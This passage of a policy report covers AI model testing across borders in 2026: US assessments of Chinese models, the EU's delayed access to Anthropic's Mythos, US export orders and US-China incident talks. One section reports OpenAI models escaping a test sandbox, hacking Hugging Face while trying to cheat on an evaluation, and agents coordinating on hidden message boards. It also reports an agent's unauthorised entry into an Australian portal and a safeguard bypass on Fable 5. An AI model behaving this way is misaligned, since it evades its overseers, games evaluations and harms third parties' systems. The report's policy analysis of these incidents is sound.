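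### The label "adversary" and Beijing's replies

When CAISI published its first DeepSeek assessment, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it proved that "American AI dominates". The *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* story (2025) in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post quoted "adversary AI" near the top. Lutnick also called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", a warning that applies to French models as much as to Chinese ones.

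The later assessments are more restrained, and the one on GLM-5.2 includes several results that favour Z.ai. But the current mandate published by NIST still refers to "adversary SI systems", and politicians decide how to use the findings. In November 2026, the House committees cited the American office's finding on GLM-5.3 in a report that compares Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment and recommends building an American alternative. They concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking. That claim was stronger than the best independent estimate. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months.

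China's best-documented replies in 2026 concern distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers, rather than CAISI's tests. The two subjects are hard to separate because American accusations of distillation came at about the same time as the test results. On 22 July a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, and on 23 July the British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3. *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'* (Gokce, 2026) reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, also on 23 July, credited the country's progress to "self-reliance" and objected to "politicizing" technology.

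In September, after three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce called the charge baseless. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry argued that American companies also distil Chinese models and that Washington applies a double standard. It threatened countermeasures but said it was still willing to talk with the American government on equal terms. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the accusations, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

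Britain has met similar resistance. When its National Cyber Security Centre warned of Chinese hacking with AI, China's Foreign Ministry replied that such claims would damage Britain's credibility in cooperation on AI safety, and called for new rules under the United Nations (Global Times, *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*, 2026). The reply was not about the Kimi K3 test, but a government that regards British warnings about hacking as political is unlikely to accept a British test of a Chinese model's hacking ability as neutral.

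Z.ai has responded mostly with its own test results. It reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding flaws in code. On ExploitBench, at least, both the company and the American office found that Chinese models were improving quickly but were still behind the best American ones.

### Chinese tests of American models

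Chinese institutes have tested American models too. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in July 2025, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models from both countries for seven kinds of risk, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and deception. They used a yellow line to mark an early warning and a red line to mark danger they consider intolerable. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models had already crossed the yellow line.

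The Shanghai researchers' work overlaps with CAISI's mainly on hacking, where the two sets of 2025 results are compatible but measure different things. CAISI found that American models were better at hacking than DeepSeek's, while the Shanghai researchers found that no model from either country was yet good enough to cause alarm. Neither result is a reliable guide to the models of late 2026. The biology results cannot be compared directly, because CAISI measured how readily GLM-5.2 answers questions, while the Shanghai researchers judged how dangerous a model's abilities are.

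Chinese testers also have difficulty evaluating the strongest American models, which are closed and which their developers do not offer in China. A Chinese institute that gains access must usually test the public version with its filters on, whereas CAISI measured the capabilities of American models with some of those filters disabled. The Chinese institute would therefore underestimate what the American model can do. It might also be suspected of distillation, because sending a model thousands of questions and recording the answers can look much the same.

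### Could the findings be shared?

The technical results are a reasonable basis for shared findings. Anyone can download the models, and, at least for GLM-5.2, CAISI describes its test settings in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat much of the work. British and Japanese testers have already studied the same models. A European official could learn a good deal from the American assessment about how well GLM-5.2 can hack, and could check the most important parts.

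The assessments are more of an obstacle to agreement between Washington and Beijing than a basis for it. China had no say in the questions, the American office publishes findings about Chinese models while withholding those about American ones, and members of Congress use the results to argue for keeping Chinese models out. These conditions would make even an accurate test hard for Beijing to endorse. The office could remove the second objection itself by publishing comparable results for American models.

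OpenAI's gpt-oss would be a practical model to start with, because it is American and has open weights, so a Chinese institute can download it as freely as CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2. If each side ran the same public hacking tasks on both models and published its settings, each could check the other's work without sharing secrets. They would have to leave out tests of political narratives, because CAISI may count an answer against the model even if it satisfies a Chinese regulator.

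## European enforcement and the dispute over access to Mythos, 2026

A European laboratory can download open models such as GLM-5.2 or gpt-oss without permission, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model. In 2026, European officials learned that they might also need the US government's consent to test the strongest American models. The dispute concerned Mythos, a series of Anthropic models with exceptional hacking ability. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited about five months to test one.

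### From April to September

Anthropic announced the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. It thought a general release would help attackers too much, so it gave the model only to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, began with 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model straight away and published an assessment, in which it reported a significant advance on earlier models but left open whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that Politico asked about the model, only Germany's BSI said it was talking to Anthropic, and those talks had not led to a test.

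By May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic and still had no access to Mythos. OpenAI had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos.

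The American government was part of the difficulty. Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*, citing CNBC's sources, reports that Anthropic told Brussels it needed the American government's permission, and that the administration generally opposed sharing the model with other governments. No published American rule restricted the model at the time.

Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, after a meeting in San Francisco, and the Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June. The terms had not yet been settled. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* reports that one sensitive question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return.

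On 9 June Anthropic released two new models, Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners and Fable 5 for the public. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department prohibited Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

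On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company was still coordinating with the government over its international partners.

The shutdown had spared some early users of Mythos Preview, including the security company Dragos. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA was cut off, but the agency was still negotiating and probably did not yet have working access.

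On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) calls this a partial success, because ENISA would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by then.

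| Model | British institute | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Tested in April | No test reported |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June | ENISA testing Mythos 5 by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | No access as of September | No access as of September |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber | Not reported | Access in May |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release | ENISA testing it by 11 September |

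The export order explains only part of ENISA's wait. About 15 weeks passed between Anthropic's offer and the Commission's announcement, and the controls were in force for 18 days of that time. During the rest, the two sides negotiated the type and scope of access, while the US government kept an informal say over who outside the country could use Mythos.

### Voluntary access and the AI Act

Anthropic gave ENISA access to Mythos 5 voluntarily, making the offer two months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for GPAI models. Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement". The powers to demand documents and evaluate models belong to the Commission and its AI Office, so ENISA does not supervise Anthropic even though it tested the model. Neither side has published terms that would show whether the AI Office may use the results.

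It is less clear whether the Commission could have insisted. In April, Laura Caroli, who had worked on drafting the Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. The Commission's guidelines do extend the Act to some models that a company uses only internally, but that exception would have been an uncertain basis for a demand. The Commission also had no enforcement powers yet.

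The release of Fable 5 changed the legal position because the duties attach to a model, whatever name the company sells it under. From 1 July Europeans could buy Fable 5, which was built on the same model as Mythos 5. After 2 August the Commission could probably have ordered an evaluation of that model under Article 92, including versions with fewer safeguards. It may have preferred to avoid a legal dispute with Anthropic when a voluntary arrangement was close.

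Mythos 5.1 raises Caroli's problem again, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. The AI Office has little power over it unless a version of the same model is on sale in Europe. A developer can therefore keep its most capable model away from European supervisors by not offering it in Europe, but it loses customers there.

### The export order and its legal basis

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the restriction in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Anthropic had to obtain an individual licence before exporting Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". In the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no specific reason for his concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive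 to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic noted that the order also covered its foreign employees in the United States.

The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same flaws. Other motives may have contributed. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and stresses that almost everything publicly known about the decision is second-hand.

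The letter rested on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach certain foreign military intelligence services. The regulation itself, BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds a few more countries, such as Iran and North Korea, by reference to another list, but none of these countries is in the EU.

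Lutnick's letter nevertheless applied to the whole world. The department could argue that Chinese or Russian intelligence might obtain access through a user in any country. That worry is reasonable for a hacking model on general sale, but it is a weak argument for excluding a European government agency with secure premises. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

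The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, which was new. A user who sends a question to a model through a programming interface receives an answer but no weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none.

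Four members of the House, two from each party, asked in a letter of 18 June whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 law (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Because the department lifted the controls within three weeks, a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

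### How an export rule can block a European evaluation

Suppose the AI Office wanted to evaluate an American model while an order like this one was in force:

1. The Commission adopts a decision under Article 92 and asks the developer for access through a programming interface.
2. On the Commerce Department's reading, giving European officials that access is an export, so the developer has to apply for a licence. Inviting the officials to California would not help, because letting a foreigner use controlled technology inside the United States counts as a "deemed export".
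3. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with "a presumption of denial". The section allows only a narrow exception, for the US government's own agencies.
4. If BIS refuses or does not answer in time, the developer can break American law, or it can defy the Commission and risk a fine.

Chinese companies face a similar conflict under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, but that article still lets a foreign tester query a Chinese model over the internet, which the American order prevented.

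A European fine would be hard to justify in such a case, because the developer could argue it had no lawful way to comply. The Commission's other sanction, restricting the model in the EU, would be pointless while American law already kept it out. The case is harder when Washington lets European customers use a model but keeps regulators from examining it fully. Something close to this happened in July and August, when Fable 5 was on sale in Europe and ENISA was still waiting for the version with fewer safeguards. The Commission could then have threatened to restrict the model, but doing so would have taken a popular product away from European businesses.

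The order covered the models but not reports about them, so Anthropic could presumably still have sent Brussels its own test results or those of the British institute, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release. Reusing that evidence would have been quicker than waiting for access, although the AI Office could not have checked it independently.

### American testers first

The British institute's privileged position also depended on Washington. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted time to secure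 American systems first. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the senior administration official as saying that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The request may already have had an effect. Earlier in September, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes Anthropic as declining to submit a model for the second time in a month, but "declined" may be the wrong word if the White House had asked the company to wait. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release,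 which fits the policy if American agencies saw the model first. OpenAI has said it submitted Astra to the federal testing process.

President Trump's June executive order put American agencies ahead of a developer's other trusted partners, and in September the White House seems to have put them ahead of an allied government too. If the American review takes the full 30 days that the order allows and the developer then releases the model promptly, the British institute will have almost no time to test it before release. Developers would also lose out, since the institute has found vulnerabilities in their models.

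On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the policy and that American developers could again give the institute early access. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary published in the Straits Times, adds that Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions. The evidence for the reversal therefore comes from one newspaper, whereas Bloomberg had separately confirmed the original request.

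As far as is known, the administration used no law or published rule to impose the policy or to withdraw it. Britain has a closer testing relationship with the United States than any other country does, and an informal request was apparently enough to interrupt it. An agreement on evaluation would need to say when each partner gets access to a model, since even a very good foreign test is of limited use for a release decision if it starts after the release.

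### The first information requests

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information to providers of GPAI models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU and dealt with the requests directly, and 29 August was a Saturday. The Commission may also have sent the requests in batches.

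The Commission sent some of the requests to developers of the most advanced models, asking about safety, security, independent external evaluations and how they monitor their models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with European copyright rules. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they included Chinese companies, according to Arab48.

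Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for replying with false or misleading information. The rule for GPAI models is stricter, and Mondaq notes that a provider can be fined for not answering.

The questions about external evaluations could matter for coordination, because an American developer that had given a model to the US standards body or the British institute for testing would have good reason to mention it in its reply. The AI Office could then learn which foreign tests exist, and perhaps obtain the reports, without an agreement between governments.

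Little has become public since. In October Regnier said that the rules had already forced providers to hand over information, but he declined to give details, according to an AFP article in The New Indian Express. By early December the Commission had announced no fine and no Article 92 evaluation of any model, but it seems to be preparing for evaluations. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts has begun to meet, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop, the AI Office also asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The term usually refers to evaluators who work inside the developer's company.

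### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while the Commission was preparing to enforce the Act, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, the site from which CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2. The models were trying to cheat on the evaluation they were taking, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

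Governments that run similar tests would want to know about such an escape within days, because their own test environments might have the same weakness. There is little sign that an official channel gave them such notice. OpenAI informed the public in July. In August it added that AI agents had coordinated on undetected message boards for months before the attack, according to Bloomberg's summary. A foreign tester who relied on the July announcement would have missed this. Neither OpenAI nor any government has said publicly which authorities were notified, when, or under what duty.

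OpenAI may well have had to file a report with the AI Office. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents already applied, although the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to submit a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Act may not cover the intrusion at Hugging Face, for two reasons. It defines a serious incident by its outcome, such as a death, serious harm to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and the intrusion may not have been severe enough. The models were also being tested when they escaped, and four members of the European Parliament argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development. The Commission disagrees, and no court has settled the question. Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if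 a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

If the AI Office did receive a report, it did not say so publicly. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) records a complaint from a European association of small technology companies that Europe's response had been "silence". The Office may have received a confidential report, but its public silence did not help other authorities that might have needed the information.

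No federal law in the United States required OpenAI to report the incident. On 9 October the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, though the legal force of this statement is unclear. The statement concerns reports to the American government, which has no known duty to pass them on.

In an earlier case, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health data portal in June and gained unauthorised access to files, but Australian officials did not disclose this until 23 September. Press reports in July described the Hugging Face intrusion as the first of its kind, probably because reporters did not know about the Australian breach. Australia belongs to the international network of AI institutes, but the network's published work covers testing methods and does not include a procedure for warning members about incidents.

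Authorities would find it simpler to warn each other about failures than to recognise each other's test results. An authority could tell its partners which kind of test environment failed and what the model did, without sharing test questions or accepting anyone's judgement. Article 78 of the AI Act already allows such exchanges under a confidentiality arrangement.

### How much leverage Brussels has

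The Commission maintains that its rules are "fully fit for purpose". The possible fines are large enough to worry even OpenAI or Google, and the Commission can point to some results. It has sent questions to American and Chinese developers, at least some of which have answered, and ENISA obtained Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the enforcement powers took effect. The timing might be a coincidence, since the US government was also relaxing its position over the summer.

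Those powers work best for obtaining documents. A company can answer written questions from its files, and the June export order would not have stopped it from doing so. But the US government can prevent live access to a new model, and has shown that it is willing to. An EU official, speaking anonymously, acknowledged to AFP that the difficulty over Mythos could arise again.

The same official said that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. The EU also has to expect retaliation. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Campaigners drew the opposite conclusion from the pressure. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped to organise an open letter on enforcement, told Soares that the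 first three to six months, four of which had passed by early December, were likely to set the tone for years.

Staffing also limits enforcement. The AI Office has around 125 employees, including 36 in the unit that evaluates models. The British institute, which enforces no law, has more than 100 technical staff. The AI Office's headcount was about the same in October as in April, so its new powers do not seem to have brought many new staff. Recruitment takes months, and EU pay rules make it hard to compete with AI companies. The Commission can hire outside experts for an evaluation, but it still needs enough specialists of its own to choose the tests and judge the results.

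With 36 people, the office could probably evaluate a few models thoroughly each year, which might be enough if it focused on the most capable ones. The need for American consent is harder to overcome than the shortage of staff. European evaluators embedded in a developer's offices in California would see far more than ENISA could from outside, but under the reasoning of the June order, any who were not American would need an export licence to use the model.

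## US–China talks on AI risk, 2024 to 2026

While European officials were waiting for access to Mythos, the United States was opening talks on AI risk with China. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, but they had not agreed to test any model together or accept each other's test results.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and officials from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania represented China, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing written after the Beijing summit of May 2026. The meeting produced no concrete agreement.

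In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement required little concession from either side, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and it included no way to check compliance. Even so, Asia Society calls it the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached by the time of its briefing.

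The Geneva channel lapsed when President Trump took office in January 2025. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because generalist diplomats ran the talks and no technical agency had a stake in them. A simpler explanation is that the new administration dropped its predecessor's project, and both explanations may be right. The American AI institute's testing agreements with developers survived the change of president, so a link between technical agencies might have survived it too.

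### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi revived the idea of AI talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but the US issued no matching statement at the time. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the trade negotiations that led to the dialogue, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

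Bessent met China's vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. He said afterwards that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line", and that he wanted the two sides to settle which dangers mattered most. His examples were uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" and as part of trade consultations.

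Four days later Xi visited the White House. That morning Trump had posted that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and had named the Department of Justice as America's guardrail. WBJB's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026) reports that Beijing had just dismissed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposal to slow AI development as unfair. Xi nonetheless told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control and work together against its misuse, according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026).

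The two governments' written accounts of the Washington summit nearly match. Both include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. According to the White House version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they agreed "on the establishment" of the dialogue, with the next exchange "in November". The White House also reported that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text continued to use the term AI. Foreign Minister Wang Yi later told reporters that the leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse of AI jointly (PTI's *Xi-Trump summit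 advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026)), which goes further than his government's list of outcomes.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the only known link between the talks and evaluation. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as wanting to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". No public report since then describes such an exchange of best practices.

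The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the account contains no specific mechanism. At the APEC leaders' meeting the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

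The American account, given mostly in interviews on 20 November, was bolder. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first standard is stricter, since a drone that picks its own target would break it but perhaps not the second. Eight days later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

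Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi on the same day, a change from his position in September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing. Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports that Trump also told Fox News both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

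It is unclear whether the AI Dialogue has met. The Korea Times took the promised November exchange to mean the Shenzhen summit, where the presidents discussed AI, but no report of a separate session had appeared by early December. Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami (CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*). As far as is known, they have set no AI agenda for it.

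| Subject | Who has said so | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons decisions | Both, in 2024 | Agreed, with no means of checking |
| AI Dialogue | Both, in September | Agreed; no separate session reported |
| Incident channel | Both, in September | Agreed; no details published |
| Exchange of practices for testing models before release | United States | Announced by one side as an expectation |
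| Humans involved in major military actions | United States; China speaks of human control of AI in general | Announced by one side |
| "Joint guardrails" | United States | Announced by one side, without content |
| Global rules for AI | China in favour, United States against | Refused by Trump |
| Slower development, as Amodei proposed | China against | Refused by Beijing |

### What the incident channel would carry

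The September texts do not define an "incident". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Bessent's remarks in New York suggest he mainly had in mind out-of-control agents and attacks by private hackers. A narrow definition like that would be easier to use, because if every intrusion involving AI counted, the channel would soon fill with reports of ordinary cybercrime.

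Whoever answers a call must be able to read technical evidence and reach someone with the power to act on it. Bessent has the president's trust, but his staff is small and the Treasury has little experience with AI. The NSA has the experts, but it also conducts hacking operations, so its Chinese counterparts would have reason to doubt its reassurances. China's foreign ministry can take a call at any hour but cannot give orders to the security services. The best pairing for the first call is probably CISA on the American side and CNCERT, China's computer emergency team, which works with the CAC. Both teams would also need a direct line to their own political leaders.

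The two militaries plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication, so officials would also have to decide which channel to use when an AI system enters a military network.

### When an agent breaks in without orders

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, Christopher LaRoche asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. *The Straits Times* quotes him as saying that a hotline would be "a step in the right direction".

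Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and enters the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. Events might go as follows:

1. The supplier notices the intrusion and traces it to rented servers in the United States. To its engineers, this looks much like the work of American intelligence.
2. Beijing asks Washington for an explanation. The American officials may honestly know nothing, because the developer may not have noticed the escape or may not have reported it.
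3. The officials find the developer, which shuts the agent down and searches its logs.
4. Washington tells Beijing which machines the agent entered, at what times, and what it changed. The Chinese engineers compare this with their own records.
5. Beijing decides whether to believe that nobody gave the order.

The order of these events matters a great deal, and a rough calculation shows why. Say Chinese analysts start out 90% sure that the intrusion is deliberate, which means odds of 9 to 1. Each message from Washington should change those odds according to how likely it would be in either case:

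new odds = old odds × (chance of the message if deliberate ÷ chance if accidental)

A denial in reply to a question is almost no evidence that the incident was an accident. If Washington would deny 95% of accidents and 90% of deliberate attacks, the odds of a deliberate attack become 9 × 0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 8.5, and the analysts are still 89.5% sure. An unprompted warning with logs attached is much stronger evidence. If Washington would send one after 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, the odds fall to 9 × 0.05 / 0.60 = 0.75, or a 43% chance that the attack was deliberate. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the two messages doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

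A warning's value also depends on governments not abusing it. If the analysts came to think that Washington would send a warning as cover after 30% of its real attacks, they would be about 82% sure after receiving the same message that this incident was deliberate. One false warning of this kind could therefore ruin the channel for years.

A fast warning also requires the developer to tell its own government quickly. American federal law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, and a government cannot use a hotline to give prompt warning of an incident if the company waits a week to report it.

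The most convincing evidence is also the most sensitive. Logs may reveal the software flaw that the agent exploited, and until someone repairs it, others could use it to attack other networks. Washington could at first share only the times, the addresses and the affected machines, and hold back the rest until a repair was available. That would be enough for the Chinese supplier to block the agent and check Washington's account. Washington would not need to discuss the model's weights or the questions in the test the model was taking.

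The reverse case is harder, because an agent that attacks an American hospital may be running on a Chinese open-weight model that a stranger downloaded in a third country, and Beijing would have no logs to share. The two sides would need to agree in advance that a model's country of origin is weak evidence of who is using it. Bessent did not help when he told CNBC after Shenzhen that any AI-based attack comes from "the Chinese models" (Frudd), although the models that broke into Hugging Face were American.

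### Chips, copying and secrecy

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. It targeted data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

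Xi met Trump despite the chip controls, and Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention them. The controls have not stopped the leaders from talking about AI. They could still halt the talks between officials, because Bessent and He run the AI talks alongside the trade talks, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). If the truce collapses, the AI Dialogue may well end too. American trade restrictions also directly affect possible testers such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025.

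Another difficulty is the accusation that Chinese companies copy American models through distillation. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it, but Asia Society observes that Washington can easily take this as a demand for American technology. Meanwhile, the more closely American developers work with their government on testing, the more Beijing suspects that they are part of the US security state.

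Tests can also reveal capabilities. American agencies keep their hacking benchmark classified, partly because the score that triggers concern could reveal what their own hackers can do. An exchange of "best practices" could start with public documents, such as NIST's drafts and China's published standards. That would be safe and might clear up some misreadings, but it would give each side little information it couldn't already get.

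Asia Society suggests that biological, nuclear and radiological risks may be the most promising subject for a technical exchange, since neither country wants these weapons to spread. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, and developers have begun to share the method behind the resulting safeguards. China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers the same dangers. I expect nuclear risks to be easier to discuss than hacking, because two nuclear powers have little to teach each other about basic bomb-making, while a good hacking test shows what would work against the other side's networks. Yet the incidents that made the channel seem urgent involved hacking.

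### Experts without authority

Even with goodwill, each government would have trouble choosing whom to send to talks. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which few people have both the knowledge to test models and the authority to make decisions about them.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | The US standards body; the National Nuclear Security Administration | Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other institutes |
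| Judging security threats | NSA, CISA | Ministries of State Security and Public Security |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | Industry ministry; the state planning commission |
| Diplomacy | Treasury, State Department | Foreign and commerce ministries |
| Decisions at the top | The president and competing White House offices | Xi, advised by senior party figures such as Cai Qi |

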